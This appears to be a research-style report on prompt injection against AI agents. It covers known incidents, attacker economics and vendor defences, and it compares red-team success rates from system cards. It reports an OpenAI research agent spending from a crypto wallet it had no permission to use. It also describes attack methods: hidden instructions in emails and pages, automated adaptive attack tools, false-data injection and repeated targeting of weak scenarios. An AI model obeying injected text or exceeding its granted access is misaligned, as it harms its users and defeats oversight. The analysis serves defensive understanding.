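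Brodt and colleagues identify the Freysa case of November 2024 as the first real-world financial impact. Someone posed as an administrator and persuaded an AI agent to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency. Freysa is generally described as a public contest to do this, and if so, the money was a prize rather than a loss. The attack also had only three stages, so it isn't among the 21 they count as multi-stage. They briefly mention a theft of Ethereum from an AI trading agent, but that isn't in their table either. As they describe them, the 21 attacks are evidence of what researchers could do to real products, so the total isn't a count of victims.

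The table also omits the Amazon Q and Nx attacks. Both happened within the period, but they were probably left out because they began with an ordinary break-in rather than a prompt. A count of promptware can therefore omit the Nx attack, which exposed thousands of private repositories, while including dozens of attacks that harmed nobody.

The paper is better evidence of growing capability. None of the three attacks from 2023 had more than three stages, while 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026 had at least four. Attackers who can plant instructions in an agent's memory, or make the agent pass them on, can do more damage with one successful injection. But some of the increase may come from what researchers choose to publish. A simple data leak attracted attention in 2023, but by 2025 researchers needed something more elaborate.

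### How large the known harm is

Breach statistics are a poor guide to attacks on agents because they are usually organised by how an intruder first got in. In the second half of 2025, 44.5% of the cloud intrusions Google studied began with software flaws and about 27% with stolen or misused credentials, according to Particle.news' *Exploit-Driven Hacks Overtake Credential Abuse in Cloud Breaches, Google Warns* (2026). If someone had used Cline's stolen token to break into a customer's systems, the case might have counted as a stolen-credential intrusion.

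Reports about AI and breaches also often describe criminals using agents, which isn't evidence that outsiders are taking control of other people's agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes criminals who combined an AI coding chatbot with prepared instructions and compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. Spain's data protection agency has reported the country's first breach of personal data by an AI agent, and that agent also appears to have been the attacker's tool, judging by Muncaster's *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (2026).

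The report behind the SiliconANGLE article is slightly more relevant. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) notes that attackers are also going after companies' proprietary AI assets and stealing access to paid AI services. But using someone's AI subscription without permission is different from turning the owner's agent against them.

Some incidents involve no attacker. On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model that needed to test a trading app spent tokens from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. Nobody outside OpenAI had manipulated the model. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that these were test tokens with little real value.

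Cryptocurrency theft allows the most direct comparison between attacks on agents and ordinary crime, because both kinds of loss can be measured in money. The two Bankr thefts together took between $370,000 and $640,000. In April 2026 alone, according to Bitcoinist, attackers took $280 million from Drift Protocol and $292 million from Kelp. The Bankr thefts equal at most about a thousandth of that total. If the second Bankr attacker used stolen keys, the amount taken through agents falls to about $200,000, most of which came back. Google Cloud describes a North Korean group that stole millions in cryptocurrency from one organisation by abusing its ordinary software and cloud systems, without deceiving an AI agent.

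No comparable figure exists for the attacks on programming tools. The Nx theft was clearly serious, and leaked secrets can cause further losses long after an attack, but agents played only a small part in it. The agent played a large part in the Cline attack, but the intruder did little after getting in. These cases are therefore much stronger evidence that such attacks could do serious harm than that they have already caused large losses.

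The confirmed cases are concentrated in programming tools and cryptocurrency. Attackers might prefer these targets because a coding agent can often run commands where valuable passwords are stored, and a trading agent can make payments that are hard to reverse. Both may also read text that any stranger can post.

But these are also places where outsiders can easily see an attack. Anyone can look up a transfer on a public blockchain or compare two releases on npm, and the Nx attackers uploaded their stolen data to public pages. Attacks on assistants that read a company's mail and documents are harder for outsiders to see. They make up six of the 21 recent attacks that Brodt and colleagues list, but none of the five cases with confirmed victims. Criminals may not have attacked these assistants successfully, or the victims may not know. Even though the Nx data was public, Wiz had to notify more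 than 50 large organisations itself, and the vast majority said they had not heard about it before.

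## How many targets there are, and what an attack costs and pays

The number of agents worth attacking largely determines how much an attack can earn, so the claims that few people use such agents and that attacks don't pay need testing together. Surveys from 2026 show that many people use agents and that use is growing, but that far fewer are willing to let agents handle money. Research on the economics of online crime, much of it older than these agents, also explains why criminals can leave a real and common weakness alone for years.

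### Agents in use

Large companies are adopting agents faster than smaller ones. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents, meaning it had gone beyond experiments and pilots in at least one part of the business. The figure was 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, it stayed at 22%.

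These percentages count respondents, whether their organisation runs a dozen agents or ten thousand, so the number of agents may have grown much faster than the share of organisations using them. McKinsey had 595 respondents from large organisations, which gives the 40% a margin of error of roughly four percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. The survey also suggests that many of the 82% of enterprises that Arslan counts as deploying agents are only trying them out.

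Coding agents are among the most common. About two in ten respondents said their organisation was scaling them, rising to 31% at large organisations. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026) breaks the survey's figures down by department: 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. A knowledge-management agent searches a company's documents, as Copilot did in EchoLeak, so it can be worth attacking even if it can't make payments.

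Chatbots are still far more widespread than agents. In McKinsey's survey, 47% of respondents said their organisation was scaling chatbots throughout the business, compared with about 20% for agents. This fits Schulhoff's impression that most of the systems companies deploy can't do much damage, though it doesn't confirm his figure of 99%.

Spending is growing faster than the share of organisations that use agents. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* estimates that companies spent $177 billion on deploying AI, more than four times the market's size a year earlier. Menlo is a venture capital firm that describes itself as Anthropic's partner, so it benefits if people believe the market is booming. The total covers every kind of AI, so it can't be used to work out the number of agents.

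Consumers seem to be further behind in adopting agents. According to Marketplace's *Is AI solving the right problems for consumers?* (2026), the vast majority use free chatbots to search the web and do not have agents managing their lives. Marketing Brew's *Global consumers are using AI, but it hasn’t yet translated to shopping* (2026) describes a survey of 28,000 people in 17 countries by the marketing agency VML. It found that 82% used AI, but AI tools accounted for only 2.7% of the purchase stage of shopping. Even that share may not involve agents making payments, since people can consult a chatbot and then pay on the shop's own website.

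A small share of consumers can still be a large number of people. Claude's Chrome extension alone has more than 3 million listed users, so a lack of users no longer explains why attacks on browser agents are rare.

Companies deploy customer-service agents to talk to strangers, so an attacker can open a chat and doesn't need to plant anything. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) presents tests in which customers use direct prompt injection for profit. A customer who talks an agent into an undeserved refund can collect it easily because the company sends him the money. The company can limit its loss by capping refunds, as OpenAI suggests when it compares agents with human staff.

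### What people let their agents reach

Menlo has also surveyed consumers about the access they give to agents. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* (2026) quotes these results:

| Access given to an agent | Share of consumers |
|---|---|
| Email | 36% |
| Web browser | 33% |
| Messaging apps | 31% |
| Cloud storage | 29% |
| Calendar | 27% |
| Health apps | 23% |
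| Financial accounts | 20% |

It's unclear from the quoted passage which consumers Menlo asked. If the 36% referred to all US adults, it would be more than 90 million people, which is hard to reconcile with Marketplace's description. The percentages probably refer to people who already use AI or agents, so they would show how freely those users grant access, but not how many mailboxes are exposed.

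An AI assistant with access to a financial account also can't necessarily spend from it. PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Money Prompt* (2026), based on monthly surveys of American consumers, reports that more of them are connecting AI assistants to their bank and card accounts for help comparing products, understanding fees and planning budgets. An assistant that can only read a bank statement could leak it to an attacker but couldn't send the attacker money.

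Far fewer people want AI to manage their money directly. Between July and September 2026, 16% of respondents were interested in this, down from 20% in the autumn of 2025. Even among the heaviest AI users, only 41% were interested. The number who have actually done it is probably smaller. If the reluctance lasts, the number of agents could rise quickly and still leave thieves with few consumer agents that can make payments. That would complicate Komoroske's claim that a massive attack hasn't happened only because adoption is still early.

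A thief needs an agent that can both pay and read something he wrote. Separate percentages for each kind of access don't show how often the two go together. If they were unrelated, about 7% of Menlo's consumers would have given agents access to both email and a financial account (0.36 × 0.20 = 0.072). The true figure could be anywhere from zero to 20%, but it is probably above 7%, because people who trust an agent with one account are more likely to trust an agent with another, though not always the same agent.

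### The expected profit

The rough calculation in the first section, N × s × v > c, did not distinguish between reaching an agent and reaching one that can do what the attacker wants. Including that difference gives

expected profit = N × q × s × v − c.

The new term, q, is the share of the N agents the attack reaches that can do what the attacker needs, and s is now the share of those capable agents that obey. As before, v is the average gain from each success and c is the total cost.

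As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 agents read a malicious page, 2% of them can pay without asking their users, 1% of those obey the page, and each agent that obeys pays $200. Two of the 200 agents that can pay this way obey, and the attacker takes $400 before costs. If only 0.1% obey, the expected income falls to $40, and most attackers would earn nothing, because the chance that none of the 200 agents obeys is about 82% (0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82).

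Proofpoint found criminal tools advertised from about $150 a month. An attacker could pay for a month with $400 but not with $40. At the higher success rate, each agent reached is worth four cents, so the attacker would need to reach 3,750 agents to recover the $150, or 37,500 at the lower rate.

The result depends just as much on q, the share of agents that can pay without asking. If q were 20%, the result would rise from $400 to $4,000. But makers may protect the agents that can pay best, for example with a pause before each purchase, so the success rate in the formula has to come from tests on those agents.

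For someone who already runs a scam, the cost c of attacking agents too can be close to zero. They can add a hidden paragraph to a page that already deceives people, and a handful of successes would make the effort worthwhile. The $3 licence page that Zscaler studied made the same offer to human visitors, so any payments from agents would have been extra income. This weakens the argument that criminals won't bother with agents while people are easier to deceive. Some early attacks on agents are therefore likely to be additions to familiar frauds.

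A single coding agent can be worth as much to an attacker as all 10,000 agents in the example. Suppose that one attempt on an agent like Cline's has a 1% chance of leading to a malicious release, and that the attacker could make $10 from each of 4,000 computers (about the number of downloads in that case). The attempt would be worth $400 on average, the same as the whole campaign against shopping agents.

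If the attacker made a hundred independent attempts, he would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), which would bring in $40,000. Real attempts aren't independent, and a project's developers might notice a hundred strange bug reports. Even so, the number of agents is a poor measure of danger, because an attacker doesn't need many targets if one of them can pass his software on to thousands of people.

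### Why criminals leave most weaknesses alone

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tried to explain why most of the roughly two billion people then online escaped harm. In one survey, 90% reused passwords across accounts, and a fifth had used a pet's name or an important date as a password. Yet estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked in a given year below 5%.

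Much security advice assumes an attacker who studies one victim and goes for the weakest point. Florêncio and Herley argue that this can't describe ordinary online crime, because there are far too few attackers for every user to have one. A criminal who wants money from strangers attacks huge numbers of people at once and has to make a profit on average. The calculation can be written as

expected profit = (1 − F) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + …) − C.

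For each person attacked, p is the chance that the attack works on them and G is what the attacker would gain. F is the chance that someone else, such as the victim's bank, stops the fraud, and C is the cost of attacking everyone. The sum in the second bracket is N × q × s × v, added up one person at a time.

Their best-known example is the dog's name used as a banking password. Suppose 1% of people do this, and a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attacker then gets into one account for every million people he attacks. If a hundred criminals have the same idea, they all get into the same account, so the average return falls by another factor of a hundred. The dog owner's password is terrible, but he is safe because too few people share his habits to make the attack worthwhile.

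An attack can also fail commercially because the average victim has too little to steal, because banks stop most of the fraud, or because criminals have a better option. Researchers found a way to make card terminals accept a stolen European card without the correct PIN, but thieves had little reason to use it because terminals in Europe also accepted American cards, which didn't require a PIN. Google gives a similar explanation of why attackers long ignored prompt injection.

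Records of attacks on ordinary software show a similar concentration. An article published by the computing association USENIX (2018) reports that a handful of vulnerabilities carry several orders of magnitude more risk than most. If agents follow the same pattern, most of the flaws that researchers disclose will never hurt anyone, so a long list of disclosures is poor evidence of future harm. But a few flaws could do nearly all the damage, so a long run of harmless ones is also weak evidence that agents are safe.

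### Where agents differ from passwords

Florêncio and Herley's argument depends partly on variety. People choose bad passwords in many ways, so no single guess opens many accounts, and the researchers conclude that diversity can protect a population better than strength does. Agents vary much less, because many run on the same few models.

Attackers can also subscribe to the same agent product as their targets, test texts on their own copy, and publish only one that works. Someone guessing bank passwords has to test each guess on a real account, where the bank may notice.

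A low average success rate is less reassuring when attackers can rehearse. A rate of 1% could mean that each agent has a 1% chance of obeying any given text, or that one text in a hundred works on nearly every agent and the rest work on none. In the invented example, an attacker who published a text at random would expect $400 in either case. But in the second case, an attacker who finds the working text by rehearsing can publish it and take close to $40,000 from the 200 agents that can pay. Rehearsal raises s but not q, because it doesn't reveal which users have given their agents access to money.

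Defenders still have an advantage because makers can update every user's agent at once. In 2009, 80% of users were running outdated versions of Flash, a browser add-on, so criminals could keep using known attacks long after a fix existed. Someone who develops an attack on an agent has less time to recover the cost, though the five months that EchoLeak went unfixed might be enough.

Florêncio and Herley say their model covers consumers whom strangers attack for money, and leaves out vandals, people with a grudge, and spies who pursue one organisation for months. Such attackers don't need to make a profit, and spies have plenty of reasons to persist against a large company, so the model is least useful for the large organisations where McKinsey found agents spreading fastest.

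### Finding the agents worth attacking

Herley's companion article, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, looks at attacks that take individual effort for each victim. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and that the attacker must succeed once in every 20 attempts to cover his costs. He then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among people worth attacking as among everyone else (0.05 ÷ 0.0001 = 500).

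Few signs are that reliable. A screening mammogram gives a positive result about 14.5 times as often for women who have breast cancer as for women who don't, and doctors have had decades of research and millions of cases to improve the test. A criminal also has to find many victims before he can learn what they have in common.

In the invented example, only two agents in 10,000 can pay and will obey the attacker. An attacker who targeted agents one at a time would need a sign 250 times as common among those agents as among the rest, but he can't see from outside whether a shopper's agent holds a card number.

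An attacker can avoid having to find worthwhile targets by attacking everyone at once, with text on a web page or in a mass email. Most recipients can be useless to him as long as each costs almost nothing to reach. However, Herley points out that attacks that reach millions of people are hard to hide and attract both defenders and competitors.

A hijacked agent could also help an attacker pick out the valuable targets. If he gets it to report which accounts and tools it has access to, he could save his own effort for those targets. Herley's thief had to log in to an account to learn what was in it.

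Attackers can easily see how valuable some targets are. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) argues that an attacker who works on victims one by one needs their value to be visible and concentrated in a few of them. Popular open-source software meets both conditions. Anyone can look up how many people download it, and often whether an agent answers its bug reports. A public blockchain shows how much a cryptocurrency wallet holds.

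This may help explain why the confirmed compromises involve programming tools and cryptocurrency rather than shopping agents, even though consumers far outnumber software maintainers. It is less reassuring for large companies, because an outsider who can't see a finance director's mailbox can still guess that it is worth reading.

### Labour, attempts and automation

Individually prepared attacks used to be very expensive because they required human labour. TU Dresden's *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (2010), a set of slides on Herley's paper, compares two attackers with the same budget. One sent 350 million spam emails and earned $2,800. The other would spend an hour, valued at the minimum wage, on each victim and could reach only 386 people. To earn as much as the spammer, she would need to take roughly 900,000 times as much from each person she contacts.

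The spammer could not afford to pay people to personalise emails even a little. According to the slides, personalising an email might make it 4.5 times as successful, but this would be profitable only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each message.

Language models can do some of this work cheaply. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a paper on deceiving AI agents that trade shares, puts the cost of generating one false news item at less than a cent. At a cent per person, $2,800 would pay for individual messages to 280,000 people, while the attacker who spent an hour on each victim could reach 386. But the spammer reached over a thousand times more people than that 280,000, and a cent pays only for the text, not for an hour of research into someone's life. Automation therefore removes much of the old disadvantage of personal attacks, but they still cost more than spam.

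An attacker also has to find a text that works. The adaptive attacks tested at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH used around 250 rewrites, and most still failed. A program can produce the rewrites. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that one automated attack tool generated 147 million tokens, using 51 hours of processor time, to work through the whole AgentDojo test bed. Assuming a suitable graphics processor rents for $3 an hour, that would cost about $150.

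Commercial products can take more work to attack. Salt Labs, a team of security researchers, emailed hidden instructions to Manus, an AI agent that users can connect to Gmail. TechRadar reports that Manus recognised the first attempt as malicious and warned its user. The researchers tried several ways of disguising the instructions before an obscure one made the agent run their code, and Manus warned the user only after running it. The attack no longer works, so a criminal who had done the same work would have to start again.

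The three months spent on EchoLeak would cost tens of thousands of dollars in wages even for one skilled engineer, far more than a few $200 payments would bring in. Depending on the target, the cost of developing an attack can range from a little computing to months of expert wages. These figures come from researchers, who don't have to hide their identity or launder money and who usually stop once an attack works. Criminals have further costs, though they can also copy what researchers publish.

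### Turning access into money

A thief who gets into a bank account still has to get the money out, and Herley explains that banks can reverse most transfers once someone discovers the fraud. So thieves recruit "money mules", who accept the stolen money and send it on in a way that can't be reversed. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits what thieves can earn from stolen bank passwords. Herley also reports that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

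He also gives a price for hijacked computers, about $100 to $180 per thousand in developed countries. At that rate, the 4,000 downloads of Cline's altered release would have been worth $400 to $720, far less than the $40,000 in the invented example. The price is more than ten years old and applies to ordinary computers. Programmers' machines often hold tokens that give access to other systems, as the attackers who compromised Nx knew, and a criminal who could use them could make much more. But that would take further work on each victim, so the attack would lose some of the advantage of scale.

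An attacker who targets trading agents may earn far less than the damage he causes. The paper on trading agents estimates that one false report, such as the arrest of a company's chief executive, can lead each agent that reads it to place or withhold about $16,000 of orders. By trading ahead of those orders, the attacker could make about $10 per agent. With 1,000 agents, he would affect $16 million of orders and earn $10,000, and he would need capital and a brokerage account to do it. This attack uses false news rather than injected instructions, but an attacker who used injected instructions would have the same difficulty collecting his profit.

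The amount v therefore measures the criminal's income, not the victim's loss, which can be very different. Someone who deletes a company's files earns nothing but may cost the company a lot of money. Poor returns are a reason to expect fewer attacks by thieves, but they don't make a successful attack less harmful or deter an attacker who wants to cause damage.

Attacking an agent avoids some of the obstacles that password thieves face. Florêncio and Herley list warning signs that banks look for, including logins from unfamiliar places and transfers to strangers. An agent in the user's browser acts from the user's usual location, so a location check would not catch the attack. A payment to a stranger would still look unusual, and the bank might stop it or refund the customer.

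Agents that control cryptocurrency wallets are unusually attractive targets because no bank can reverse a transfer. The thief in the Morse code case didn't need money mules. Small card payments may also escape attention, but they bring in very little. In the invented example, if all 200 agents able to pay had bought the $3 licence, the seller would have made $600.

The two Bankr thefts don't help much in estimating v for ordinary users, because one victim was a chatbot and stolen keys may explain the other theft. Estimates of q are no more reliable. McKinsey's survey doesn't count agents, and Menlo's percentages don't show how many agents can both read a stranger's message and pay without asking. The companies that make agents could count such agents from their customers' settings, and that number would be much better evidence of the danger to consumers than the total number of users.

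## Whether built-in protections stop attacks

The makers of agents can lower s, the share of agents that obey an attacker, more directly than any other figure in the profit calculation. Their own tests suggest they have lowered it a great deal since early 2025. Some protections make an agent less likely to obey, while others limit the damage when it does.

### What each kind of protection can guarantee

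Developers train their models to ignore instructions in emails, web pages and other outside material. In adversarial training, an attacker, often another AI model, writes hostile texts, and the developer trains the agent's model to resist the ones that work. This makes the agent less likely to obey such instructions but can't guarantee that it never will, because the model still receives instructions and data as one text.

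A filter is a separate program that checks material before the agent acts on it and flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. Filters give no guarantee either. OpenAI says these "AI firewalls" usually miss fully developed attacks. A filter would have to work out that a plausible email about last week's staff meeting was deceptive, often without the information it would need.

A confirmation request makes the agent stop and ask its user before it does something risky. How well this protects the user depends partly on what triggers the request. If ordinary software holds back every payment until the user clicks, the model can't skip that step, but if the maker has only told the model to ask, a deceived model may not realise that it should. In both cases the user has to understand what they are approving.

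Limits on the agent's tools, data or spending are the only protection that can give a firm guarantee. An agent with no means of payment can't pay anyone, even if it is deceived. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes an agent called Vendy that ran a vending machine in an OpenAI office. GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker, got Vendy to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. Even if the model was still deceived, a minimum price built into the payment software would have prevented the 50-cent offer, and a check on who had placed the order would have prevented the cancellation. But limits protect only against the harms their designer thought of, and they also prevent some legitimate uses, such as a discount below the minimum price.

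### Safe Url and Google's layers

OpenAI treats prompt injection much as companies treat social engineering, in which fraudsters deceive employees. It advises developers to put the same controls on an agent as they would on a human in the same job.

Most of the attacks OpenAI sees on ChatGPT try to make the assistant send secret information from a conversation to an outsider. In most cases OpenAI knows of, the model refuses. For the rest, OpenAI built a check called Safe Url, which looks for information from the conversation in whatever the assistant is about to send to a third party. If the check finds any, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way to do the task. The same check applies to searches and page visits in Deep Research, the product that ShadowLeak targeted.

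Safe Url checks the data an agent is about to send rather than the content it reads, so it doesn't have to detect whether that content is deceptive. It also shows the user the data that would be sent, which gives them something specific to judge. Thacker recommends a similar approach for assistants that leak data through web addresses. The check doesn't prevent harms other than leaks, such as an agent buying the wrong product or misjudging a job applicant. OpenAI doesn't report how often Safe Url misses a leak.

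OpenAI says that most attacks fail, yet one email attack worked 50% of the time in its testing. These can both be true because OpenAI's claim covers every attempt it knows of, including the crude ones. A capable attacker would use one of the more effective attacks.

OpenAI has also said it doesn't expect a complete solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports a December 2025 statement in which the company again compared the problem to scams, which nobody has fully solved either. The statement accompanied an update to the Atlas browser. OpenAI's automated attacker had found that a hostile email could make the browser's agent send the user's boss a resignation letter instead of writing the out-of-office message the user had asked for. After the update, the agent detected the injected instruction and asked the user what to do.

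The attacker finds such weaknesses by trial and error. It proposes a text, a simulator predicts how the agent would respond, and the attacker uses the record of the agent's reasoning and actions to improve the text. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents*, OpenAI thinks its access to the agent's reasoning could keep it ahead of outside attackers.

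But outsiders can automate much of the same search. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Rose and colleagues) describes a tool that watches a web agent at work, chooses where on a page to place hostile text, and revises the text after each failure. It needs no access to the agent's code. The tool found 44 attacks on four web applications, including three that began in one application and did harm in another. The researchers tested it in a simulated web with three models and two agent programs, so the results don't show how well it would work against a commercial product with all its filters on.

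The Decoder argues that OpenAI's comparison with scams shifts responsibility to users, because scams exploit human weaknesses, which training can reduce, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that only the maker can fix. The objection is partly fair, since OpenAI advises people to use agents logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions, which takes effort and makes an agent less useful. But the comparison with employees also implies that the company must limit what a deceived agent can do, as OpenAI does with Safe Url.

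Google combines all four kinds of protection in Workspace, its office suite, which includes Gmail and Docs. Gavish describes central rules for when the user must confirm an action, which web addresses are safe, and which tools the agent may use in sequence. A rule about tool sequences could, for example, stop an agent from sending anything out straight after reading a stranger's email. Google can change these rules within its existing software, so it can respond to a new attack faster than it could retrain a model. It also generates variations on each newly discovered attack and uses them to retrain its filters and Gemini.

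Google tests each defence by attacking Gmail, Docs and other products with the defence on and then off, which is a good way to find out what it contributes. But Gavish reports only that training Gemini reduced the success rate of attacks, without giving the rates, so outsiders can't tell how much protection Workspace users have.

### What the newest tests measured

Anthropic and OpenAI do publish rates in the system cards for their new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it simply as more resistant than Opus 5. The system card also reports that in some respects the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions.

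The July card for Opus 5 shows how much the results depend on the setting. The table below gives the percentage of all attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios the attacker beat at least once. All figures are for models that reason at length before acting.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
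| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 | 7.03% (23) | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
| Operating a computer, 14 scenarios | 200 | 7.14% (7) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Browsing, 129 scenarios | 10 | 31.5% (81) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

For coding and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. The extra safeguards in these settings are filters that Anthropic calls probes, which inspect what the agent's tools return. For browsing, Anthropic used texts written by professional testers and switched on auto mode, which combines the probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous actions.

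The browser result is the best evidence that a company can protect an ordinary user. None of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded. But with only 129 scenarios tested, attackers might still be able to beat about 2% of similar ones, and Anthropic designed both the test and the safeguards. An attacker who wants to study auto mode and find a way around it could also make many more than the ten attempts made per scenario.

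The coding result probably understates what a determined attacker could do. Gray Swan had refined its attack tool on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models, and Anthropic then used it on Opus 5. Someone who refined their attacks against Opus 5 itself would probably succeed more often. But Anthropic points out that real attackers don't normally know the exact situation in which an agent will read their text, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

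With Opus 4.8, the probes reduced successful attempts by about 70% in coding but by only 28% in computer use. Anthropic argues that auto mode's two filters fail independently because one examines what comes in and the other what goes out. This makes a single text less likely to get past both, but it doesn't prove that they fail independently, since an action that looks like part of the user's task could get past both.

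A model's resistance to attacks can also vary widely between settings. Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, followed 0.45% of the attempts in the coding test but 29.7% in the browser test when it had no safeguards. Auto mode reduced the browser figure to zero, so for some models the surrounding safeguards provide most of the protection.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar improvement. In the company's tests of indirect injection, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks and its successor, Astra, resisted 99.79%. The failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. But OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it, so the result partly reflects how well Astra learned to resist that particular attacker.

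GPT-5.6 Sol also did far worse in a different test. OpenAI gave each model a browsing task with a simulated message board but no internet connection. The board contained instructions to do things like disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of trials and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of ordinary risk, but the result shows that the 3.77% is a poor guide to behaviour in a situation the other tests didn't cover.

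### Attacks from public competitions

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to hijack leading models. These competitions are a check on companies' own tests, because the attacks come from many people with different ideas. Anthropic helped build a benchmark from one of these competitions, working with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and other model developers. Contestants attacked agents in 28 scenarios, trying to make them leak private data, destroy files or spend money, among other things. The organisers removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that tended to work on several models.

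An attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against Opus 5 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The most resistant model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others as offered to the public, with any protections their makers included, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour Claude.

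Astra's card also gives a Gray Swan attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate is about four times Opus 5's, but the two aren't directly comparable because OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810 attacks, some of them from a later competition. Sol's rate was 20.0% on the set used for Opus 5 and 27.0% on OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI's set was harder to resist.

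OpenAI's tests and Gray Swan's rank the models' resistance differently. TechRepublic lists average failure rates from OpenAI's indirect tests of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for its smaller sibling Terra and 2.94% for Luna, making Luna the safest of the three. Against the competition attacks that Anthropic used, Luna was the weakest, at 43.9% within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra. A company that relies on a single test could therefore choose the wrong model for its agent.

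Even attacks from many people become a fixed list once the competition ends, and later models can learn to resist all of them. Anthropic has retired the older Agent Red Teaming benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own tests for the same reason. Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that stronger adaptive attacks could get past defences against prompt injection. Anthropic cites their paper, *The attacker moves second*, in warning that fixed collections of attacks can create a false sense of security.

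The security writer Bruce Schneier writes in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". The system cards support the second claim but can't test the first, since no number of failed attacks would prove that no attack can succeed.

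### Why one attempt is the wrong measure

An attacker who keeps trying can have a high chance of success even if each attempt is unlikely to work. At Astra's failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts if the attempts were independent, though published tests suggest that they aren't.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
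|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, competition attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, competition attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. In every row, the measured rate is lower than it would be if attempts were independent, but much higher than the rate for one attempt.

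Attempts aren't independent because some situations are much easier to attack than others. In Opus 5's computer-use test, an extreme case, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Roughly 7.5% of the attempts in that scenario worked. If the successes had fallen at random, they would have affected about nine scenarios. Repeating similar attempts in the other 13 might never have worked.

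The risk to a user therefore depends on how often their agent meets the weak scenario. An attacker who knew which scenario was weak could target only that one. At 7.5% per attempt, he would have a 69% chance of success within 15 attempts (1 − 0.925¹⁵ ≈ 0.69), even though the overall rate is only about half a percent. A maker can reduce this risk by finding the scenarios where successes cluster and fixing those. Buyers can better judge an agent's safety if they know how many scenarios an attacker beat, as well as how many attempts succeeded.

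Adaptive attacks, by contrast, may succeed more often than independent attempts would, because an attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first. How many attempts he gets depends on whether he can practice on his own copy of the product or has to attack the target itself, where someone may notice.

### False facts and uninformative prompts

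Most of these tests measure whether an agent obeys an instruction hidden in what it reads. In July 2026, researchers from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the company Largosoft described a way to deceive an agent without giving it instructions, which they call agent data injection, according to The Hacker News. The attacker's text passes for information that the agent trusts, such as a message author's name or the result of an earlier safety check. The agent continues with its user's task but bases its next step on false information.

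Defences that look for injected instructions have little to detect in an attack that uses false data. When the researchers tested several defences designed for agents, ordinary injected instructions almost never got through, but false data succeeded up to 50% of the time. All six models they tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were vulnerable. These were older models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the rates may not apply to Astra or Opus 5.5. The newer models' low attack success rates come from benchmarks that mostly test injected instructions, so they don't show that these models resist false data.

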